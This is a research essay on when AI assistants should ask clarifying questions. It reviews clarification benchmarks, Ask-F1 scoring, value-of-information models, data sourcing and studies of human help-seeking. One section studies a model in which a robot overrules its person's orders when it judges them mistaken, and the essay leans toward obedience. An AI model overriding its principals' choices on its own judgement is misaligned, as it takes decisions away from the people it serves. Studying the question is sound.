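Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built a test of this kind from jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Several of the researchers work at Upwork. The team started with 122 software jobs that had at least eight milestones, 20 messages and $4,000 in total payments. They kept the 100 they could reproduce without the client's own accounts and check with automatic tests, which ruled out most design work.

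GPT-6 Astra then read each client's opening request and the recorded conversation with the freelancer, and listed the job's critical requirements. The client had stated some outright, and the model inferred others from context. Each requirement became a question with a reference answer, making 512 questions, three to seven per job. One question might be which cancellations qualify for a refund, and a matching test would check what the finished software does with an approved cancellation and an unapproved one. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests agreed.

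The AI under test gets an incomplete request and a folder of files, but not the original conversation. It can ask as many questions as it likes of a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has all the requirements. The client answers what the AI asks and corrects wrong assumptions, but it won't give the whole specification. If the AI asks for everything at once, the client asks which part it wants to discuss. Another copy of Luna reviews each reply before the AI sees it. This reviewer sent back the replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and 46% of those went from wrong to right.

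Once the AI decides it knows enough, the researchers freeze the conversation and start two separate runs from it. In one, the AI answers questions about the job and gets a full mark, half a mark or nothing for each. In the other, it writes the software, which must pass every test. The runs have to be separate because the AI would learn from a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund that some don't, and could use that when writing the software.

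An AI gets the same credit for a right answer whether the client stated the requirement or the AI worked it out. GPT-6 Astra gave 404 fully correct answers, although its clients had spelled out only 249 of the hidden requirements in full. At least 155 of the correct answers must therefore have drawn on the opening request, the files, partial replies or inference, and counting its questions would have missed them.

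### What the models found out and what they built

GPT-6 Astra came first of nine models on both scores, with 87.5% on the questions and 67 of the 100 jobs passed. GLM-5.3 Flash passed the fewest jobs, 39, and scored 73.2% on the questions. The two scores correlated at 0.89 across the nine models, but a more capable model will probably be better at both, so this doesn't show that understanding the client made the software work. The results for single requirements are slightly better evidence. The software passed the tests for a requirement 86 to 91% of the time when the model had answered the question about that requirement correctly, and 34 to 68% of the time, depending on the model, when its answer was wrong.

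The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Li, Wang and colleagues changed only what information two of the models could obtain.

| Model and score | No client to ask | Simulated client | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, jobs passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, questions | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, jobs passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, questions | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

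Talking to the client closed 62% of the gap between no client and full requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash. Compared with having the full requirements, Luna still lost 26 jobs in a hundred and Flash lost 32, largely because the models didn't find out things the client would have told them. All nine models tended to stop early. When conversations of unusual length are excluded, they ended with between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed. A designer can act on these findings, which didn't depend on any view about how many questions a freelancer would have asked.

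The original conversations also show when requirements came up. In conversations where some emerged after the opening request, an average of 69.2% of those later requirements appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. The timestamps can't show when the freelancer began to write code.

An AI that copied the freelancers' timing would keep some of its questions for later, which would probably have been a mistake for the two models tested. When Luna could keep questioning the client while programming, it passed 26 jobs instead of 49, and Flash passed 13 instead of 39. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up new answers with assumptions they should have dropped. Stronger models may cope better, but for these two, the freelancers' conversations were a good source of facts about the job but not a good guide to when to ask.

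### Nobody scored the freelancers

Li, Wang and colleagues did not score the freelancers who did the original jobs, so the 67% has no human baseline. Clients paid at least $4,000 for each job, which suggests that they were reasonably satisfied, but nobody ran the freelancers' software through the tests or asked the freelancers the 512 questions. Asking them now would be partly circular, because the key consists of what came up in their own conversations. A human baseline would need new freelancers with the same files and the same simulated client.

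*FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a human result to aim at. Its 49 cases come from projects by forward-deployed engineers, who work closely with a customer to turn a business problem into working software. In one case, the customer wanted each warehouse stack to hold "one product type" where possible, but hadn't mentioned that two batches of the same product counted as mixed. The engineer who had done each project listed what came out in the discussions, leaving out anything the request or the data already settled, for a total of 266 items.

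The engineer's solution, which the customer accepted, counts as 1.0. The best of 18 AI set-ups, which used GPT-6 Astra, averaged 0.551, and none reached the engineer's level in more than 6.12% of its runs. The engineer's score isn't a human baseline under the same rules, because each project took the engineer more than a month with a real customer, whereas an AI had at most twelve hours with a simulated one.

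The project also suggests how complete an answer key has to be. On four cases, Li, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra different shares of the answers and did not let it ask for more. Its average quality was 0.059 with none of the answers, 0.352 with half and 0.869 with all of them, and the last quarter of the answers accounted for half of the gain. A few missing facts can make an otherwise sensible solution worthless, and knowing them isn't always enough. In a case about restocking shops, GPT-6 Astra asked whether to use up stock in the same city before buying more, then bought an item from a supplier while the local warehouse still held 327 units.

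### Gaps that annotators planted

Both of these tests use gaps that paying customers left on their own, whereas *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses gaps created for the test. Annotators for the data company Scale AI took 300 well-specified tasks, half of them changes to existing software and half database questions. In each task they planted three to five *blockers*, facts they had removed, made ambiguous or contradicted. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how quick a stop has to be.

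Each blocker had to have one exact answer that the AI could not guess or find in the files. Annotators couldn't remove a common default such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess it. Without a way to ask, models had to fail at least 95% of the time, and with all the answers, at least one model had to succeed about 90% of the time. The AI asks through a tool that returns the missing fact if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise returns only "irrelevant question".

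With this method, the researchers know exactly what is missing and that the AI needs it, which nobody can know about a real client's request. But the rules exclude any missing detail that an assistant could sensibly infer. HiL-Bench can therefore show whether an AI notices a gap it can't fill by itself, but not how often people leave such gaps or which ones they leave. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, includes both kinds of missing detail and marks whether each can be inferred from the user's history or supplied only by the user. A good key for the client dinner would need the same marks, with Carlo's as something to infer and the allergy perhaps as something to ask about.

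Many blockers also become apparent only after work begins. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. SWE-Clar let the AI look through the files before asking, but in the main test the AI couldn't ask about anything it discovered while programming.

### Ask-F1 and the price of a question

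An assistant could fill every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues score questions in a way that also penalises irrelevant ones. They use two measures. *Recall* is the share of the gaps that the questions resolved, and *precision* is the share of the questions that were relevant to a gap. Their combination is

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and an assistant resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, while their ordinary average is 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an assistant that asks many irrelevant questions gets a low score even if it resolves most of the gaps.

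In the table, each cell gives the database tasks first and the software tasks second. A model solves a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 67.3% | 5.3% / 2.0% | 14.0% / 23.5% | 55.3% / 56.5% | 22.3% / 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 67.3% | 17.3% / 1.3% | 22.7% / 27.0% | 54.3% / 52.3% | 32.1% / 35.6% |
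| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 84.7% | 35.3% / 5.3% | 59.2% / 36.2% | 35.6% / 47.5% | 44.5% / 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 69.1% | 39.3% / 9.4% | 61.2% / 34.6% | 54.3% / 26.3% | 57.5% / 29.9% |

The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, although there were nearly four gaps to fill. Gemini asked 6.6 on the database tasks, but about two thirds of those questions did not address a gap. Of the later models that Trinh and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 solved 27% of the database tasks and 32% of the software tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39% of the database tasks and 15% of the software tasks. Newer models have replaced all of these. A small model got better at asking and solved more tasks after training that gave it 0.3 points for each relevant question, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a bonus for the share of gaps it found. Some of the improvement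 from training on database tasks carried over to software tasks, and vice versa.

On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models in the table but solved the most tasks. The numbers are small, about 14 tasks out of 150, but they show that a model can score lower on Ask-F1 and still solve more tasks.

Ask-F1 also puts a price on each question, and it's a strange one. If every relevant question fills exactly one gap, the formula reduces to

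Ask-F1 = 2h / (q + k)

where h is the number of gaps filled, q the number of questions asked and k the number of gaps in the task. From this it follows that one more question raises the expected score only if its chance of filling a gap is greater than half the current score. An assistant at 60% should ask only when the chance is above 30%, while one at 20% should ask when it is above 10%. So the worse an assistant has done so far, the more speculative its questions may be. Whether the manager is sitting at the next desk or on a plane makes no difference. A sensible price would depend on what the interruption costs, and an answer key doesn't record that.

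FDE-Bench uses the same formula, and 60 to 69% of the questions asked in every set-up were about points outside the key. Set-ups with higher recall did better work (a rank correlation of 0.83), but precision had no clear relation to the quality of the work. This is only weak evidence that surplus questions are harmless, because precision varied little between set-ups (from 31 to 40%) and a simulated customer doesn't get tired of answering.

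### What an answer key leaves out

If nobody mentioned the nut allergy, it isn't in the record and can't be in the key. Researchers who study how analysts interview customers about new software have found many such omissions. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (2024) covers 148 interviews by 134 participants. The information the participants drew out was far from complete, and they left many things they could recall out of their write-ups.

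This limits what an answer key can reward. Suppose an AI asks a client about a need that the freelancer never thought of. The simulated client knows only the listed requirements and the project documents, so it can't give a useful answer, and the question would lower the AI's Ask-F1 score. An AI can do as well as the people in the record by this standard, but if it asks better questions than they did, some of those questions will count as mistakes.

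I think the more serious difficulty is that a record doesn't simply uncover wishes that were there all along.

 

*How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (2022) compared customers' first ideas with the requirements that analysts documented after two short interviews. The two differed substantially, and many of the documented features were not in the original idea. The client therefore came to want some entries in a key during the conversation, perhaps because the freelancer suggested them. Li, Wang and colleagues leave out suggestions that the client never confirmed, but confirmed ones can stay, and their simulated client wants all of them from the first message. Another freelancer might have produced a different list. The key then depends more on the assistant's behaviour than this position allows.

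Turning a conversation into a list of requirements can also introduce errors. A model in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) extracted the explicit requirements from twelve industry interviews with an F1 of 84.4%, a score that falls when the model misses a requirement or adds a false one. According to *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025), human analysts also overlook requirements in a transcript or add some from their own knowledge that nobody mentioned. GPT-6 Astra may well have done better on the Upwork conversations, but it also had to infer requirements that nobody had stated, which is harder to check.

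The reviewers of SWE-Clar checked that requirements, questions and tests were consistent. That check would catch a question that contradicts its test more easily than a requirement that GPT-6 Astra overlooked. GPT-6 Astra also got the highest score on the key it helped write. It may be the best of the nine models, but it could have gained a little from reading ambiguous requests the same way as the key's author. FDE-Bench avoids this problem because the engineer wrote the key, although an engineer may tend to remember the requirements that shaped their own solution.

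Finally, a key shows that the assistant needed a fact, but not that asking was the best way to get it. An assistant can ask the right question and still fail to meet the requirement. When agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked about a requirement the user had left out, they went on to meet it in 14 of 20 cases on tasks that involved taking an action, but in only 10 of 33 on tasks that involved finding information. The choice of jobs can also introduce bias. SWE-Clar includes only jobs with at least 20 messages, so it would leave out a freelancer who understood the client at once and hardly needed to write.

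### Getting hold of the records

Few real records of delegation are public. The best known is the Enron email collection, which US energy regulators released in 2003 after investigating the company. The version most researchers use holds about half a million messages from some 150 people, many of them senior managers. The Avocado collection comes from 279 email accounts at a defunct technology company, and researchers have to sign an agreement to use it. Both contain many instructions and replies, but they seldom show the finished work or whether the boss was happy with it. WildChat and similar public collections record people instructing an AI rather than another person.

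The newer tests are published without the records they were made from. Li, Wang and colleagues released their tasks, questions and tests but none of the original conversations, and they replaced business data with synthetic records. This protects the clients, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the key with what the clients wrote.

The researchers describe these protections in detail but don't say whether clients and freelancers consented to this use. Upwork users can choose whether their data trains the models that personalise the site, but not the ones that detect fraud. Unless users opt out, the company's privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy* (2026), gives it a perpetual licence to use what they send or receive on the platform to "improve AI models". Li, Wang and colleagues don't say whether they relied on this licence.

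Private buyers are acquiring much larger archives. In November 2026 a bankruptcy judge allowed Google to buy the internal data of Spirit Airlines, which had shut down in May, for $10 million. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that the data includes about 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages. The flight attendants' union had objected that the sale protected customers better than employees. It withdrew the objection after Google agreed to exclude medical, drug-testing, safety and disciplinary records, to let an independent assessor review the de-identified data, and not to try to identify anyone.

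Hong (2026) reports in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that one of the union's earlier worries was that the de-identified data might still preserve "referential integrity", which would let someone follow the same records through the archive. But a researcher who wants to know what "the usual place" meant has to follow the same manager and assistant through eight earlier dinners. If the buyer breaks those links, the employees are safer, but the researcher can no longer trace the common ground between the manager and the assistant.

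Smaller companies are selling their records too. Gizmodo reports that SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, has opened a platform where those startups can license their Slack messages and emails. Enron, Avocado, Spirit and these startups all failed, which makes their records a questionable guide to good delegation, but this matters less if one only wants to know what people needed to find out. Such sales may become harder. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a bill in Washington State would prohibit employers from selling workers' messages for AI training, even after de-identification.

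## The case for calculating when to ask

An answer key can show that the assistant had to find out about the nut allergy, but not whether finding out was worth interrupting the manager. Some researchers would calculate that from how likely a mistake is, how serious it would be and how much trouble the question causes, regardless of how many questions a human assistant would ask.

Information has value because it can lead to a better decision, and it is worth getting only if that value outweighs the burden of getting it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace this idea to a 1961 book on statistical decisions by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Howard.

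### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) applied this reasoning to office software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the lead. Horvitz's program, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment for the user to check, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

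Each option has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if not. If p is the probability that the user wants one, the expected value of an option is

p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

and the program should take the option with the highest result. Here are some made-up values:

| Option | Appointment wanted | Appointment unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1 | 0 |
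| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

With these, LookOut should do nothing when p is below about 27%, fill in the appointment when it is above about 78%, and ask in between. The thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so it should act when less sure. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. For example, if it couldn't tell which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the right week.

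### Eighteen minutes against five

The dinner booking needs only two of these options, because the assistant has to book something. Let p be the chance that "the usual place" isn't Carlo's, L the cost of putting a wrong booking right, and c the cost of a question. An assistant that books without asking can expect to lose p × L. One that asks loses c, assuming the answer settles the matter. It should therefore ask when

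p × L > c

Suppose a wrong booking takes 60 minutes to repair and a question takes 5 minutes, including the time the manager needs to get back to work. At a 30% chance of booking the wrong restaurant, the expected loss from not asking is 18 minutes, so the assistant should ask. At 5%, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so it should book without asking. The break-even point is 5/60, or about 8%.

These minutes have to be comparable. If the manager spends the five minutes, the assistant spends the sixty, and the manager's time is worth four times the assistant's, the question takes the equivalent of 20 assistant minutes, which is more than the 18 it saves even at 30%. The answer also has to arrive in time. If there is an even chance that the restaurant fills up first, the question saves only 9 of the 18 minutes.

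Dong and colleagues use a more general version. The value of a question is the expected result of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best choice now. Their program subtracts a penalty for asking each question, asks the one with the highest remaining value, and stops when no question has a value above its penalty. However uncertain the assistant is, a question has no value if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. For example, an assistant that has no idea whether the guests drink red or white wine gains nothing by asking if it would book the same table either way.

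Calculating when to ask has an advantage over telling an AI to ask whenever its confidence is low, because a confidence threshold ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues had models identify an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a patient, worth 10, with the same penalty for each question. Their program kept asking about the patient for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. The penalty can also rise when the manager is busy, which is impossible with Ask-F1.

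### Looking the answer up

An assistant may be able to find the answer without asking anyone. Suppose it can search the manager's card payments in 2 minutes, with a 50% chance of finding out which restaurant the manager means. The expected costs, in minutes, are then:

| What the assistant does | 30% chance of the wrong restaurant | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 18 | 3 |
| Ask, then book | 5 | 5 |
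| Search, and ask if that fails | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Search, and book if that fails | 11 | 3.5 |

If the assistant would otherwise ask, searching first saves time on average when the search takes less time than the chance of success multiplied by the time a question takes, which here is 2.5 minutes. The assistant should therefore search first if the chance of success is 30%, but at 5% the search is a waste of time.

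A failed search also makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the answer may not be in the records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work through a case where the records contain the answer with 60% probability, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, and the second about 21%. Under their assumptions, an agent waiting for a reply should keep searching until five searches have failed. It should send the question at once if notifying the person is no worse than a delay of one and a half periods (the unit of time in their model), and only after three failed searches if notifying is as bad as a delay of eight periods.

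Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other useful work may need to ask sooner, because it loses little by waiting for a reply, while each search for the answer takes time from that work. In one of their examples, the probability that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of work.

Letting an agent withdraw a question has a similar effect, because the agent can ask early and cancel if it finds the answer first. In the same example, this lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, although the human again answers 75% of the time instead of 50%. Two agents can both be right and ask at very different rates, which is a problem for judging agents by how often they ask.

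### How the value of an answer falls

So far, the assistant has asked its question before starting work. If it asks after booking a table and sending the guests the address, the answer can save only part of the hour. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, cited earlier for its counts of how often models ask, is mainly an attempt to measure how the value of an answer declines as the work proceeds.

Its 84 tasks come from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which removed information from complete instructions and sorted it into four kinds. A *goal* is what to produce, which is unclear if the instruction is only "write the summary" and doesn't say which summary or for whom. A *constraint* is a rule or limit, such as the budget for a "reasonable" flight. An *input* is a source, such as which dataset is "the latest", and *context* is background knowledge, such as who belongs to "the team".

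*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* turned off the models' ability to ask questions and supplied the missing information in a casual user message. The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, based on how many actions the model usually needed with complete instructions. For comparison, the study also ran each task with complete instructions and without ever supplying the missing information. A model had three attempts under each condition and passed if at least one succeeded. The table gives pass rates for the cases with a usable pattern.

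| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Goal, coding tasks | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Input, coding tasks | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, coding tasks | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

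On tool-use tasks, learning the goal early improved performance by 38 percentage points. Learning it 30% of the way through improved performance by only 10 points, and learning it 70% of the way through didn't help. These tasks are short and usually have one correct approach, so a model that starts with a wrong approach has little room to recover. Learning the inputs early helped less than learning the goal early, but the benefit declined more gradually, perhaps because models could find some of the data by exploring.

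On the coding tasks, however, a goal supplied 90% of the way through still raised the pass rate from 46% to 71%, so the abstract's claim that a goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth holds only for the tool-use tasks. According to the abstract, any clarification after the halfway point also leaves a model worse off than never asking. This fits the results for missing inputs on tool-use tasks, where the pass rate was 25% with late clarification and 33% with none, but on coding tasks every late answer did better than no answer.

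Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, and the samples for context were even smaller. The coding models did better when an input was supplied at 10% than when they had it from the start, which is presumably chance. I trust the general advice to settle the goal first more than any particular cut-off.

When the models could ask questions during simulated office tasks, on average GPT-5.2 asked its first one 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. The researchers consider this too late to ask about goals. However, supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point in these tasks, since the models passed only 20% of them even with complete instructions.

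### Several agents and one manager

A manager may have several agents at work, and answering one delays the others. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the manager can answer one question per period. Agent A's task is urgent, but A has a 75% chance of finding its own answer. Agent B's task is less urgent, and B has only a 10% chance. If only A and B are waiting, answering A is slightly better. If agent C is also waiting and has no chance of finding its own answer, the manager should answer B and let A search, because A will probably succeed and leave the manager free to answer C.

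Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score calculated for each agent separately can always put the questions in the right order. Checking every possible plan quickly becomes impractical, so Wang and colleagues approximate by calculating the lowest achievable loss for each task alone and for each pair of tasks sharing the manager. The difference is the loss added by sharing. If the manager is free half the time and two agents have nothing left to do but wait, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so the added loss is what that agent loses from two periods of delay.

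In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method was on average 0.07% worse than the best possible plan, while always asking and never searching was 31% worse. A policy that made the calculation for each agent and ignored the others was only 1.2% worse. With so few agents, nearly all the benefit comes from making the calculation rather than from coordinating the agents. Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows, and with 48 tasks it improved results by 12%.

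The researchers also tried it with GPT-6.1 Sol agents choosing suppliers for a simulated manager. Coordination saved an average of 11% when the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, though results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. In the other three settings, it saved between 0% and 2.5%.

In this model, an agent never acts on a guess. It must find the answer or get it from the human. That may suit a purchase with a strict delivery deadline, but the model leaves out inference, and most managers would want the assistant to infer what "the usual place" means.

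### When to follow an order

An assistant may also have to decide whether to follow an instruction it thinks is wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who knows what they want and a robot that doesn't. At each step the person gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The person usually picks good options but makes mistakes:

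probability of ordering an option ∝ exp(value of the option / β)

When β is close to zero, the person nearly always orders the best option, and when it is very large, the orders are almost random. Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates what the person values from all the orders so far and then does what seems best. The *autonomy advantage* is the average value of what the second robot does minus the average value of what the person ordered.

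They prove that this advantage is never negative if the robot has the right model and makes the best use of the evidence. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the manager has chosen quiet restaurants for dozens of client dinners and then, in a rush, orders a table at a sports bar on the night of a big match. An obedient assistant books it, while one that has learned from the earlier orders can recognise that this one is probably a mistake. The more mistakes a person makes, the more such an assistant can eventually gain, though it also learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

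The result can reverse when the model of the person is wrong. The client may have given the order because they want to watch the match. If the assistant's model covers only noise, price and distance, it can't represent this reason, so the assistant overrules a sensible order. In simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did far less harm. They made robots more obedient, but those robots still did better than ones that always obeyed.

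Milli and colleagues suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each of them by some set of preferences. If there are too many it can't explain, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. Simulated robots with this check did better when their model was missing features and no worse when it wasn't. The researchers advise erring on the side of obedience for now.

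I think this is right, but the choice is harder in the model than it usually is, because the robot can't ask, "There's a match on, do you still want the sports bar?" When an assistant disagrees with an order, either the manager has made a mistake or the assistant doesn't know something, and a short question will often show which. The model also includes only how the dinner turns out, and leaves out the manager's right to choose a bad restaurant.

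### Where the numbers come from

I made up the 30% in the dinner example. The main difficulty with calculating is that a real assistant would have to estimate that number, as well as how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble a question would cause. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, call collecting the true distribution of what people mean "intractable and temperamental", because the distribution varies with time, place and person.

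A language model can supply estimates, but they may be poor. Dong and colleagues asked models for the probability of each thing the user might mean. This worked well when the penalty per question was moderate. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method scored 5.01 points, against 3.65 for the best of the simpler rules they had tuned. But at the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. A correct calculation can't do worse on average than asking nothing, since asking nothing is one of its options, so the model must have overestimated the value of the answers. Newer models may well estimate better.

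The estimates don't always have to be good. With a break-even point of 8%, an assistant that puts the risk at 12% when it is really 30% still asks. Even a wrong decision wastes little time near the break-even point. At a true risk of 10%, failing to ask loses one minute on average. Overconfident mistakes waste more time, such as when an assistant is 98% sure of Carlo's but should be 70% sure.

The burden a question places on the user is harder to estimate than the risk. Dong and colleagues assume a fixed penalty for each question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds penalties for questions that take effort to read or have little justification, but someone still has to decide how much success a user would give up to avoid them. Pu and colleagues let the model judge the burden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told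 that the user was a very busy executive. The answers raised its score by 26 points for the waiting user and 17 for the executive. Whether avoiding 142 questions was worth losing 9 points depends on the value of the executive's time, which the researchers didn't measure.

Human records can help with this calculation. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from which messages led the user to schedule something. He also timed how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar, to decide how long LookOut should wait before offering help. These records supplied estimates without anyone having to imitate a human secretary.

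The same calculation applies to the assistant's eight dinners at Carlo's. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook estimate, adds one imaginary dinner at Carlo's and one somewhere else. This puts the chance that the next dinner is somewhere else at 1 in 10, for an expected loss of 6 minutes, so a 5-minute question is barely worth asking. After ten dinners the expected loss equals the 5 minutes the question takes, and after eleven it is smaller, so the assistant should stop asking. A manager who is already irritated by the question after eight dinners evidently considers it worse than losing 5 minutes, or knows that the usual place hardly ever changes.

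Records of what assistants did are a riskier source for estimating the burden of asking. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people weigh effort and uncertainty at all when deciding whether to ask. In one experiment, 125 people played roles such as a bartender who is asked "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list some of it, or ask what the customer wanted. When the list was long, they asked more often if they didn't know the customer's taste. When it was short, they tended to list everything, and uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked.

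In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before acting on an instruction. The rating rose by about 20 points out of 100 when the instruction could refer to two kitchen cabinets instead of one, but a third cabinet added nothing. Making mistakes more serious, as when the job was to break down a door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. People lean in the direction the calculation predicts, but only roughly.

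Tsvilodub and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model to the bartender choices, including the expected loss at which people start to ask. One could do the same with workplace logs. But if the assistants in those logs kept quiet out of fear of the manager, the fitted penalty for asking would include that fear, and an AI that used it would copy their habits after all. The manager's behavior, such as how long a reply took and how soon the manager got back to work, is a better guide. Even then, an AI's questions may burden the manager more or less than a person's.

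Simulated users can replace some of these records. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) note that an assistant rarely knows beforehand how useful an answer will be, so it has to predict this. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user, without using any records of people asking each other questions. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped them get closer to the image they were trying to match, with fewer questions and in less time.

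## The case against human assistants as the target

Some critics conclude that human assistants are the wrong target altogether, because fear of the manager can distort records of how often assistants ask questions. The records show what people did while a superior was judging them or while their next contract depended on a client's good opinion, so an AI that copies their behavior also copies the effects of that pressure. To support this objection, critics have to show that the pressure made people serve the principal worse. Rank and pay also give people good reasons to be careful, and an assistant is sometimes right to hesitate before interrupting the boss.

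### Looking incompetent in front of the supervisor

Doctors in training work under supervisors who can rescue them from mistakes but also grade them. In *Preserving professional credibility*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) studied how these trainees decide whether to ask for help. They watched internal medicine and emergency teams for 216 hours at three teaching hospitals in a Canadian city, and interviewed team members briefly afterwards. They then held 36 longer interviews, using filmed scenes to bring out considerations that people might not mention unprompted.

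Kennedy and colleagues concluded that trainees consider their professional credibility as well as the patient when they decide whether to ask. A companion study, *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009), describes trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary, which could put patients at risk. For the credibility study, the researchers used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from observations and interviews. This method is suited to learning what trainees worry about, but it isn't designed to count the questions they held back, so it gives no figure for correcting a standard based on human records.

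*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a 2018 review, lists what trainees fear will happen if they ask for help when they shouldn't: losing trust, autonomy or reputation, getting a poor evaluation, or comparing badly with other trainees. Trainees ask more readily when a supervisor is approachable and has said clearly when to call, and less readily when the supervisor has complained about earlier calls, although such complaints may matter only in borderline cases. A log of one trainee's questions therefore partly reflects how the supervisor responds to questions.

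The evidence is mixed. A study of trainees in general practice found no clear sign that personal discomfort or concern about making a good impression affected whether they sought help during a consultation. The researchers thought patient safety might matter more to them. That is plausible for a doctor with a patient in the room, but someone booking a dinner has less at stake, so embarrassment may more easily stop them from asking for help.

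Holding back from asking would at least make sense for the person doing it if asking made people look incompetent. Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression* describes experiments, published in 2015, in which Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer tested whether it does. In one, 199 students faced seven questions from an IQ test. The researchers paid half of them a dollar for each right answer and the other half according to how competent a partner thought they were. Before starting, each student could send the partner a request for advice, a friendly greeting or nothing. Of the students paid for right answers, 73.5% asked for advice, compared with 32.7% of those paid for looking competent.

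Embarrassment may not explain the whole difference. The students in the second group earned nothing directly from right answers, so advice was also worth less to them.

In another experiment, 170 students finished a puzzle under time pressure and then received a message from a partner, who was really a computer. The message either asked for advice or said "I hope it went well". Students rated the partner as more competent when the message asked for advice. The effect was stronger when the task was difficult and when the partner asked the student personally. Asking about a very easy task made no difference to how competent the asker seemed, but people thought less of someone who asked them about a subject they knew they were bad at.

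So the students in the first experiment may have been avoiding a penalty that turned out not to exist in the second. That helps the critics, because it suggests that people ask less than is good for them and for the work. However, Scientific American acknowledges that "Do you have any advice?" flatters the person asked, whereas an assistant who asks "Which place do you mean?" before the ninth dinner flatters no one and might well seem inattentive. These experiments tested requests for advice, so they don't show how asking for clarification affects someone's reputation.

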